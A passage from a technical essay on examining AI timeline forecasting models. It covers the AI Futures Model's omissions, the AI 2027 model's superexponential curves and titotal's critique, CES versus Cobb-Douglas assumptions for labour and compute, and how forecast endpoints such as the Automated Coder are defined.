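| Less optimistic estimates for the years before SC | Included above | Structure: functional form |
| Slower projected growth in compute and labour | 1 year | Parameter |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year | Structure: missing variable |

The older model had no diminishing returns because its creators had unknowingly set β to zero. In AXRP, Lifland illustrates the mistake with an AI that provides a million-fold uplift. It would transform research if a company had it today, but it would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could ever be. Uplift compares AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones *facing the same problems*, but the older model used it to compare researchers at different times, when the remaining problems would be harder.

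Including experiment compute in a model limits how much AI coders can speed up software research. When labour is the only input, more coders always mean proportionally more research. Once experiments need compute, additional coders eventually have none left to run their code. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour speeds up software research by about 15x in the newer model. This limit comes from the equation for experiment throughput given earlier. Its exponent *q* is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving compute to determine the result.

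The modellers did not divide the two years for early automation between diminishing returns and lower uplift. But the bug accounted for about half of the fall in uplift, which is enough to set limits. If diminishing returns explain *d* of the two years, the bug explains (2 − d)/2 and the new functional form explains the same amount. Adding the year from experiment compute, the total for structure is

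1 + d + (2 − d)/2 = 2 + d/2

Since *d* lies between zero and two, structural changes account for two to three of the five years. Parameters account for two years, and the bug for at most one.

All these figures are rough. In a model with feedbacks, the delay credited to each change also depends on the order in which the modeller makes them. For instance, cutting early uplift delays SC by less if diminishing returns are already holding progress back.

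The AI Futures Project said that better modelling, mainly of how AI automates research, had changed its views more than new evidence had. The breakdown supports this. Of the one-year shift that came from new parameter estimates, 0.6 years reflected slower growth than expected in the time horizon at 80% success. That figure may overstate the evidence against short timelines, since the comparison left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success. The slower compute and labour paths were new projections, which depend partly on judgement.

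New evidence can still change a forecast more than changes to the model's structure do. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, because of new data and revised parameters. The Full Takeoff Model's forecast has moved even more without new equations. It originally gave a date of about 2040 with Davidson's settings, but with recent figures for compute and algorithmic progress, the AI Futures Project gets dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

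The five-year figure also depends on which outputs one compares. A variant of the older model with exponential growth in time horizon gave a date of September 2028, only three and a quarter years before the newer model's. Several newspapers made a worse comparison, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. They compared the year the group had considered *most likely* with the newer model's output at median parameters. Running a model at median parameters can also give a noticeably different date from the median of its Monte Carlo simulations, so a breakdown calculated for one may not apply to the other.

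### Omissions that came to light later

The December 2025 model had omissions of its own. The AI Futures Project has since corrected one of them and acknowledged others:

| Omission | What the model assumed | Likely effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining time | New algorithms improve AI immediately | Slower takeoff, mainly in the fastest runs |
| Data | Data keeps pace with algorithms | AC somewhat later, though it could be sooner |
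| Automation of chip design and production | AI does not affect the supply of chips | Faster takeoff, mainly in the slower runs |
| Feedback through the wider economy | Growth from AI does not pay for more compute | Faster takeoff, by a disputed amount |

**Retraining.** *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added the training run to the model. A simplified example shows why this affects fast takeoffs most. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take about 19 months, and the last takes about a week. If every doubling also requires a newly trained model, and so takes at least three months, the ten doublings take about 34 months.

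If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, the three-month minimum has no effect, because no doubling is that short. This pattern was the median case in the December 2025 model when only research taste improved. The correction therefore removes many of the months-long takeoffs but barely changes the slow ones.

Lifland guesses that adding a separate data variable would delay AC a little, at least if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on. But the effect could go either way, because data might limit progress more or less than algorithms do. One reader of the model argued that much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, which companies pay people billions of dollars to produce. If so, the model counts gains from past data spending as software efficiency and projects them forward, even if companies can't keep increasing that spending.

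Another reader replied with figures from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants had cut the training time about 25-fold in under two years, mostly through improvements unrelated to data. So at least some algorithmic progress is independent of data, but a contest on a small model can't show how much of the progress at the largest companies comes from data.

**Hardware.** The takeoff model published with *AI 2027* held the supply of chips fixed. The AI Futures Model lets compute grow, but on a preset path, so AI that could design better chips or run factories would not change it. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks its model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years. Automating chip production takes longer than automating software research, though Lifland thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. New factories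 could matter enormously if software progress stalls and takeoff would otherwise last a decade, but they would come too late if software alone takes AI from AC to ASI in four months.

Omissions can push different parts of a forecast in opposite directions. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC, but a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. Data and unknown mistakes were reasons to expect a longer wait for AC. The model also leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy, which was a reason to expect a faster takeoff after AC.

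**The wider economy.** GATE includes the feedback that the AI Futures Model leaves out. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes hardware and algorithms more efficient, so the same money buys more effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The model also determines how much output people consume and how much compute goes to training AI rather than running it. Epoch AI (2026) reports that more than a fifth of yearly output can go into AI in these simulations, even when investors do not know how much of the economy AI will be able to automate.

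Adding this loop should shorten a slow takeoff, but forecasters cannot yet use GATE to estimate by how much. Epoch AI says it still needs to calibrate the model with real-world data and adjust the equations before GATE can produce realistic predictions. The AI Futures Project also points out that GATE's creators do not claim it models the period after full automation of AI research well. The missing feedback matters most to the AI Futures Model during that period.

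There is also a serious argument that the loop is slow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding but expect this to affect economic growth with "long and variable lags". They consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. If they are right, a takeoff of two or three years would be over before AI had made the economy much richer.

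The argument from Moll and Imas is a good reason to leave growth in total output out of a short takeoff model, but a weaker reason to leave out investment, which depends on what people expect AI to earn. Investors can buy chips before the economy grows, as they do after the wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model.

### The cost of adding variables

One objection to searching for missing variables is that every new variable needs new numbers, and often nobody knows them. To include experiment compute, for example, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. Its 90% range ran from 2 to 201 times the normal speed. The group says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

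More parameters also give modellers more opportunities to arrive at the answer they expected. The August 2026 update acknowledges that its three forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose values. They tried not to look at the results first, but one of them had seen a simplified model's results before setting some of the values. Checking dozens of estimates also takes so long that most readers will have to trust whoever made them.

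Adding a variable does require a guess, as the objection says, but so does leaving it out. A model with labour as its only input assumes that experiment compute never runs short. That assumption is a worse estimate than a range from 2 to 201, because it is almost certainly wrong and nobody can see it. The wide range at least produces a wide spread of results, which forecasters should report when they know so little.

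A sensible compromise is for the examiner to first add the variable in the simplest possible way and run the model with a low and a high value. If the forecast hardly changes, the variable can stay out, with a note explaining why. If the forecast changes by years, the modeller should include the variable even without good data. Where nobody can change the code, a calculation like the one for retraining time can often show roughly how large the effect is.

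Even so, a more complete model will not necessarily give a better date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues came to expect SAR in 2027, much closer to the older model's dates than to the December 2025 ones. This does not show that the older model's structure was right, because its early date came partly from a bug and a missing feedback. It does mean that correcting some errors can make a forecast worse if other errors had been offsetting them.

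### When an omission does no harm

An omission is harmless for forecasting if the missing variable moves in step with one that the model includes. Suppose that AI progress depends on compute and data like this:

yearly progress = (growth in compute)^0.7 × (growth in data)^0.3

If compute grows 4x a year and data 2x, progress is about 3.2x a year. A modeller who has never thought about data can fit the same history perfectly with compute alone, using an exponent of 0.85. The forecasts will be correct as long as neither growth rate changes. If data then stops growing, actual progress falls to about 2.6x a year, while the compute-only model still gives 3.2x. Five years later, the model overestimates total progress by a factor of 2.8.

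In other technologies, such a coincidence can last a long time. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues predicted the costs of 62 technologies in two ways, from the date alone and from the total amount produced so far. The second method was only slightly better, because production usually grows exponentially, which makes the date a good stand-in for it. But a model that used only the date could not predict what would happen to costs if production stopped.

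An omission can also be harmless because the missing process is too slow to matter in the period the model covers, or because something else always takes longer. Economic feedback with a ten-year lag has little effect on a two-year takeoff, and a three-month training run has little effect when each doubling takes a year. Both judgments depend on the length of takeoff, which the model is supposed to estimate, so the examiner has to check them across the whole range of simulations. A variable that makes no difference at the median can still matter a lot in the fastest or slowest tenth of runs.

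Finally, an omission that is harmless for one question may matter for another. Someone who only wants a date for AC loses little if the model leaves out the training run, since AI's contribution to research is still fairly small for much of that time. A government considering limits on compute needs the training run included, because such limits could make each run take longer. As a second reason for adding it, Lifland and colleagues said that the model can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

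## Checking how the variables are combined

A model can include the right variables and still combine them wrongly. Two choices of functional form matter a great deal in AI timeline models. One is whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster, and the other is how well extra research labour, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute. In both cases, the rival equations produce similar results near present conditions but very different results further away.

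### Faster-than-exponential growth

Suppose an AI's time horizon takes T months to double, and each later doubling takes a fraction *d* less time than the one before. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. The first doubling takes T, the second T(1 − d), the third T(1 − d)^2, and so on. Adding up the first *n* of them gives

total time = T × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

As *n* increases, (1 − d)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches T/d without exceeding it. Infinitely many doublings finish within that time, and the horizon passes every finite length before it ends.

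An AI with a horizon of 1 hour needs 14.3 doublings to reach 20,000 hours, which is about ten years of full-time work. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the AI gets there in 86 months under plain exponential growth. Under superexponential growth with a *d* of 0.1, it gets there in 47 months, and all later doublings, however many, fit into the next 13 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | From 1 hour to 20,000 hours | Horizon becomes infinite after |
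|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 174 months | Never |
| The same length | 86 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 62 months | 120 months |
| 10% shorter | 47 months | 60 months |
| 20% shorter | 29 months | 30 months |

The choice of curve also affects how much the other parameters matter. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 200,000 hours, adds 20 months to the exponential forecast but only 4 months to the superexponential one with *d* at 0.1. Two forecasters who disagree widely about the horizon an AI needs can therefore arrive at similar dates if they both use the superexponential curve.

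Early data barely help to choose between the curves. After one year, the exponential horizon is 4 hours and the superexponential one is 4.3 hours. An exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time, 5.7 months, would match the superexponential curve at that point but would still take 81 months to reach 20,000 hours.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used both curves. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizons at 80% success, starting at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, another of the modellers, chose a month and a half. The program calculated when the trend would reach that threshold, added time for the AI to become cheap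 and fast enough, and then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research.

Superexponential growth had 45% of the weight, and in those runs each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Before any allowance for faster research, the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, compared with 45 and 73 months on the exponential curve.

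The Monte Carlo simulation drew different doubling times for different runs, but it used the same 10% in every superexponential run. The published spread of dates therefore didn't include uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland let that number vary in an update the following month.

The modellers' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", started with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks. It then used the same growth curves for a shorter stretch and added several estimated delays for skills the benchmark does not measure.

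### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The modellers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length later that year. They conceded several points and rejected most of the rest.

The formula T/d does not include the current time horizon, so changing the starting horizon does not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite. titotal cited a Reddit user who had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. With that change, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and its median was 2035.

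The modellers replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The horizon would then become infinite after 163 years instead of 45 months. But it also means that the two parameters depend on each other, and the program let people change one without the other.

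The original write-up gave several arguments for superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against superexponential growth, because if older models waited longer for release, progress between models was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The modellers also accepted that a recent speed-up in the METR data was weak evidence, since it could be a temporary jump or a faster exponential.

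The modellers put more weight on two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If some finite amount of effective compute is enough to produce such an AI, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. titotal had objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense, because it would describe a task that takes a person forever. They answered that the horizon is measured relative to humans, so an infinite one means only that AI reliably completes any task a human can, however long it takes the human.

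The second argument is that planning, breaking a job into parts and correcting mistakes are useful in almost every long project, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project should therefore need relatively little improvement to manage a 2,000-year one. titotal doubted this for language models because they learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long jobs than of week-long ones.

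After considering the criticism, the modellers decided they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Their arguments support some eventual acceleration, but not this particular curve, in which doublings start to shorten immediately and always by the same fraction. Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what the numbers would imply for the model. The estimates suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, and Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. The modellers tried other formulas, found no better one that was equally simple, and kept the original for their next model.

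Lifland's May 2025 update had already allowed for a delay. It randomly sampled the horizon at which acceleration begins, with about a 90% chance that acceleration begins eventually. titotal thought this made even less sense, because recent METR data could no longer support a curve that was still exponential today. The update seems to describe Lifland's views better than the original did, but no data supported the choice of starting points.

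The program assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that this would rise to about 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it implied current progress was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

The cause was the interpolation bug mentioned earlier. The program interpolated the speed on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.06 halfway between 1.1 and 8.5. For past dates, the speed fell below 1, which would mean that AI assistance had once slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *gain*, which is the speed minus 1. That gives a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point and keeps it from ever falling below 1. The correction moved the median date of a superhuman coder nine months later.

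Fixing the bug also made the superexponential curve fit old time horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The modellers admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because they had not compared the curves with those horizons before publishing. If they had, they would have found the bug.

titotal also complained that the "exponential" curve was not exponential, because the program applied the speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. The superexponential curve was therefore accelerated twice. The modellers added a note that the names describe growth before AI speeds up research. A model can include both effects if they have different causes, but a faster trend in recent data cannot count as separate evidence for each.

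A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a smooth curve running through past time horizons into the future, but titotal found that the timelines model had not produced it. The modellers had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, although their model used 10%. They later discovered that a bug had given the drawn curve another functional form. They apologised and added trajectories from the real model. Someone checking a forecast against such a graph should first confirm that the model produced it.

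The modellers fixed these errors, others found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they had found themselves. Lifland's median under the simpler method then moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The modellers considered revisions of this size normal in a young field, and argued that a flawed model still informs decisions better than intuition alone. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good record of matching data.

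### The same choice in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model kept the superexponential formula but applied it to effective compute instead of time. At the default median setting, each doubling of the horizon needs 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. The date therefore also depends on how quickly effective compute grows.

This parameter still has a large effect on the forecast and accounts for METR's range of 2028 to 2049 for AC. The effect is smaller but still important in the December 2025 forecast from Kokotajlo, who prefers superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. Switching that forecast to an exponential trend, with every other parameter unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

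Kokotajlo then tried an exponential with a doubling time of about four months, in line with recent data, and got 2030. A user can therefore recover most of the five years by changing a parameter, as in the invented example with compute. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether the other settings should stay the same. Someone who switches to an exponential trend is probably interpreting time horizons differently, and might also choose a different threshold for AC.

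This sensitivity is one reason the AI Futures Project added other ways of setting the threshold in August 2026.

### Combining labour and compute

The second choice concerns the inputs to research. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES for short:

Y = (a × C^q + (1 − a) × L^q)^(1/q)

Here Y is research output, C is compute and L is labour, all measured as multiples of their present level. The weight on compute is *a*, and the exponent *q* sets how well one input can replace the other. The AI Futures Model's equation for experiment throughput is a version of this function.

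The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 / (1 − q). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would change its ratio of compute to labour if their relative price changed by 1%. The function is named for its assumption that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

The formula breaks down when *q* is exactly zero, but as *q* approaches zero it turns into a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

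Y = C^a × L^(1 − a)

The two functions look similar but behave very differently when one input grows without limit. In the Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can raise output to any level. In a CES function with a negative *q*, output can never exceed a^(1/q) if compute stays fixed, which is the kind of limit described earlier for experiment throughput. The table shows output with equal weights and constant compute.

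| q | σ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | 1,000,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | None |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9x | 13x | 46x | 102x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x |

With 10 times the labour, an exponent of −0.15 gives almost the same output as Cobb-Douglas. With a million times the labour, the outputs differ by a factor of more than 20. Researchers studying companies that had increased their labour tenfold would struggle to tell the two apart, even though only the −0.15 exponent puts a ceiling on output.

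Kwa and Lifland disagreed about which form to use. Kwa's simple timelines model uses Cobb-Douglas. Lifland preferred a slightly negative exponent because, under Cobb-Douglas, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa did not find that so implausible, and argued that the choice has little effect on the date anyway because the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times in the period that matters. The equal-weights example partly supports this. With 10 times the labour, the two forms differ by about 10%, but with 100 times the labour, Cobb-Douglas gives 10x and an exponent of −0.15 gives 6.8x. METR acknowledges that the choice matters most in the fastest simulations, which also worry people most.

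The ceiling depends heavily on compute's weight, *a*, which usually gets too little attention. With *q* at −0.15, reducing the weight from 50% to 30% raises the ceiling from 102x to about 3,060x, and increasing it to 70% lowers the ceiling to 11x. Anyone quoting a ceiling for a given exponent should therefore also give the weight. One can estimate it from a company's research budget. If the company buys inputs in the cheapest mix, compute's share of that budget equals the weight at present input levels.

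### Estimates from company data

The exponent matters because it helps determine whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions. Suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that compute stays fixed. Let λ be the exponent on research effort, which is below 1 if parallel work is less effective, and let β be the rate at which progress gets harder, as in the AI Futures Model. Explosive growth then requires:

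| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − a) × λ greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β less than 0 |

For example, with λ at 0.8, β at 0.6 and equal weights, there is an explosion if σ is above 1 but not otherwise. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion would require progress to get *easier* as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They therefore tried to measure σ.

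Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour, in which case σ is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of wages divided by the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

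In their second specification, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, although compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. At the first estimate, 1,000 times the labour alone would raise output about 330-fold if the two inputs had equal weights.

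Both estimates use data from the same companies and years. Their disagreement is structural, since it depends on whether the model treats compute or the number of frontier-sized experiments as the input to research.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu did not have separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second specification explains 98% of the variation, but this means little because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Later estimates suggest that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results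 if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was constant.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different subsets of the data and other methods. In every version, the second specification gave an elasticity near or below zero. The first specification mostly gave values between 1.5 and 2.8, but calculating compute prices differently reduced it to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, although an elasticity below 1 makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With a standard error of 0.10, the result is compatible with exactly 1. At equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325x, whereas 2.58 implies no ceiling.

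Estimates from other industries have similar problems. A study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. If the same value applied to AI research and the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited labour could make progress only about six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that the value applies. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise production, tend to be closer to Cobb-Douglas.

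Davidson also questions whether frontier-sized experiments are the bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer such experiments than ten years earlier. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips, and researchers may be able to learn enough from small ones. These arguments seriously challenge the second specification, but they do not rule out a bottleneck that appears only when labour becomes much more plentiful than compute.

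Davidson thinks the exponent probably lies between −0.2 and zero. This range rests mainly on a judgement that unlimited AI labour could speed up research by more than 30 times, which at equal weights rules out exponents below −0.2. It is reasonable to derive the exponent from an intuition about the maximum speed-up when data are scarce, but that maximum cannot then count as a finding of the model. Davidson put the chance of a large software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%.

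More recent work has not settled the value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes the 2025 results as inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and the cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

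One can also measure the current strength of the feedback without choosing a full equation for research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much AI capability adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms add to capability. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs. Their rough estimates for the first and third are 1 and 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents launched, but is rising.

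This calculation avoids the CES function only for the present moment. If labour and compute are complements, the second elasticity will fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, and the feedback could pass the threshold and later drop back below it. Estimating how long an acceleration would last still requires knowing how the inputs combine.

Some newer models leave out how experiment compute combines with labour. The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but analyses only how AI labour replaces human labour. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore apply only if compute for training and experiments does not become a bottleneck.

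### Testing a functional form

METR's series had only 11 points in mid-2025, which limited how well past data could test the equation. titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the superexponential curve with research speed-ups and nine in a fuller one. The data could not settle the shape of even a three-parameter curve. titotal fitted two such curves to the series, and the difference in fit was negligible. One was superexponential, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last, and reached infinity before 2030. The other accelerated more gently and gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

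Sometimes a model can't be tested against past data. Kwa wanted to test the simple timelines model on data from before 2026, but the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

Testing at extreme settings exposed odd results in the AI Futures Model, and it can also reveal faults in a model that fits the data well. For example, with no AI assistance, the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed must be exactly 1. The *AI 2027* program failed this test, which requires no new data.

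The range of values tested matters too. For RE-Bench, the *AI 2027* modellers fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, where the best human scores about 1.5. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached. titotal did not believe that result either, since data from before a logistic curve bends barely constrain where it will level off. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen, and the modellers clarified that the fitted curve had only informed those dates. They dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

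An equation can still be usable if its limit is strange. The *AI 2027* program stopped using the superexponential curve once the horizon reached the chosen threshold, so it never had to handle an infinite horizon. The examiner should still check how much the approach to the limit affects the forecast. Here, that approach roughly halved the time to reach Lifland's threshold.

The most useful test is to replace the equation with rivals that are about equally plausible. titotal drew six curves that could each claim to fit the METR data, if one accepted some argument for ignoring certain points, and noted when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

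| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, doublings 20% shorter each time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

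titotal endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely. The modellers liked this part of the critique and agreed that the future is hard to predict, though they still thought it worth choosing a curve and defending it.

For a fair comparison, the examiner has to refit the parameters whenever the equation changes. Keeping the old values can exaggerate the difference, because a doubling time chosen for a superexponential curve may fit an exponential one poorly. Any difference that remains after refitting comes from the equation's form.

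The examiner can also calculate when new data would begin to distinguish the rival curves. The superexponential curve from the start of this section and the exponential with a doubling time of 5.7 months both give a horizon of 4.3 hours after one year. After two years they give 29 and 19 hours respectively, a gap that noisy measurements could hide. After three years they give 415 and 82 hours, a gap that would be hard to miss. The superexponential curve reaches 20,000 hours 11 months later.

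## Checking what the model counts as the outcome

In those examples, the 20,000-hour threshold represents an AI that could take over a company's coding, and that link is a modeling choice. An endpoint combines three such choices: the event being forecast, the measurable threshold that stands in for it, and the conditions under which the forecast holds. Users can often move the threshold with a slider, but they can rarely change the event and may have to search the documentation for the conditions.

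### The event

The medians quoted earlier, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, come from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful, because in both cases Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

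The two dates are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is unclear why automating every occupation would take another 69 years.

Part of the gap probably comes from the questions asked beforehand. Before asking about all labour, Grace and colleagues asked about particular occupations and had respondents think of one that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Even for the same event, framing can change the answer, for example when a survey asks for the year the chance reaches 50% rather than the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15 years.

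The choice of event also affects the apparent trend. Compared with the survey a year earlier, the median moved 13 years closer for tasks and 48 years closer for labour. Someone could cite either number as the amount by which experts had shortened their timelines.

### A time horizon for the Automated Coder

AC is defined by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody will observe AC directly. The first release used a time horizon at 80% success as a proxy.

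Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, meaning they had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans about that long. Human working time is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but readers still can't tell from it how long a horizon an AI needs before a company can do without its coders.

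One reason to set the requirement high is that benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a company's engineers have to work out what their colleagues want and keep a large, changing program running. An AI could complete a month-long benchmark task and still be poor at this work. A reason to set it low is that a team can divide a year-long project into pieces that take a few days each. Lifland and colleagues admit it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. If coding at a company requires a skill that the benchmark leaves out, even a perfect score would not be enough.

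Forecasters have therefore chosen very different numbers. For the superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* model, Jurkovic chose a month and a half and Lifland chose ten years, a difference of a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, their forecasts would be 25 months apart even if they agreed on the pace of progress.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the horizon required for AC from three years to one. The AI Futures Project says he did this because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. If the current horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, one year is 11 doublings away and three years is 12.6. At four months per doubling, the change brings AC forward by about six months. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the difference shrinks to two and a half months.

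The event's definition stayed the same, but Kokotajlo changed his opinion about which horizon matches it. No study had compared horizons with companies' need for engineers. An examiner should therefore list a revision like this separately from a new measurement, even if both appear in the documentation as parameter updates.

The current horizon is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measurement was difficult because the model was close to the top of the benchmark, and METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 15 months at four months per doubling.

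Readers can also introduce a mismatch themselves. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart covers software tasks, so that conclusion needs an argument about the rest of the economy.

### Coding uplift and revenue

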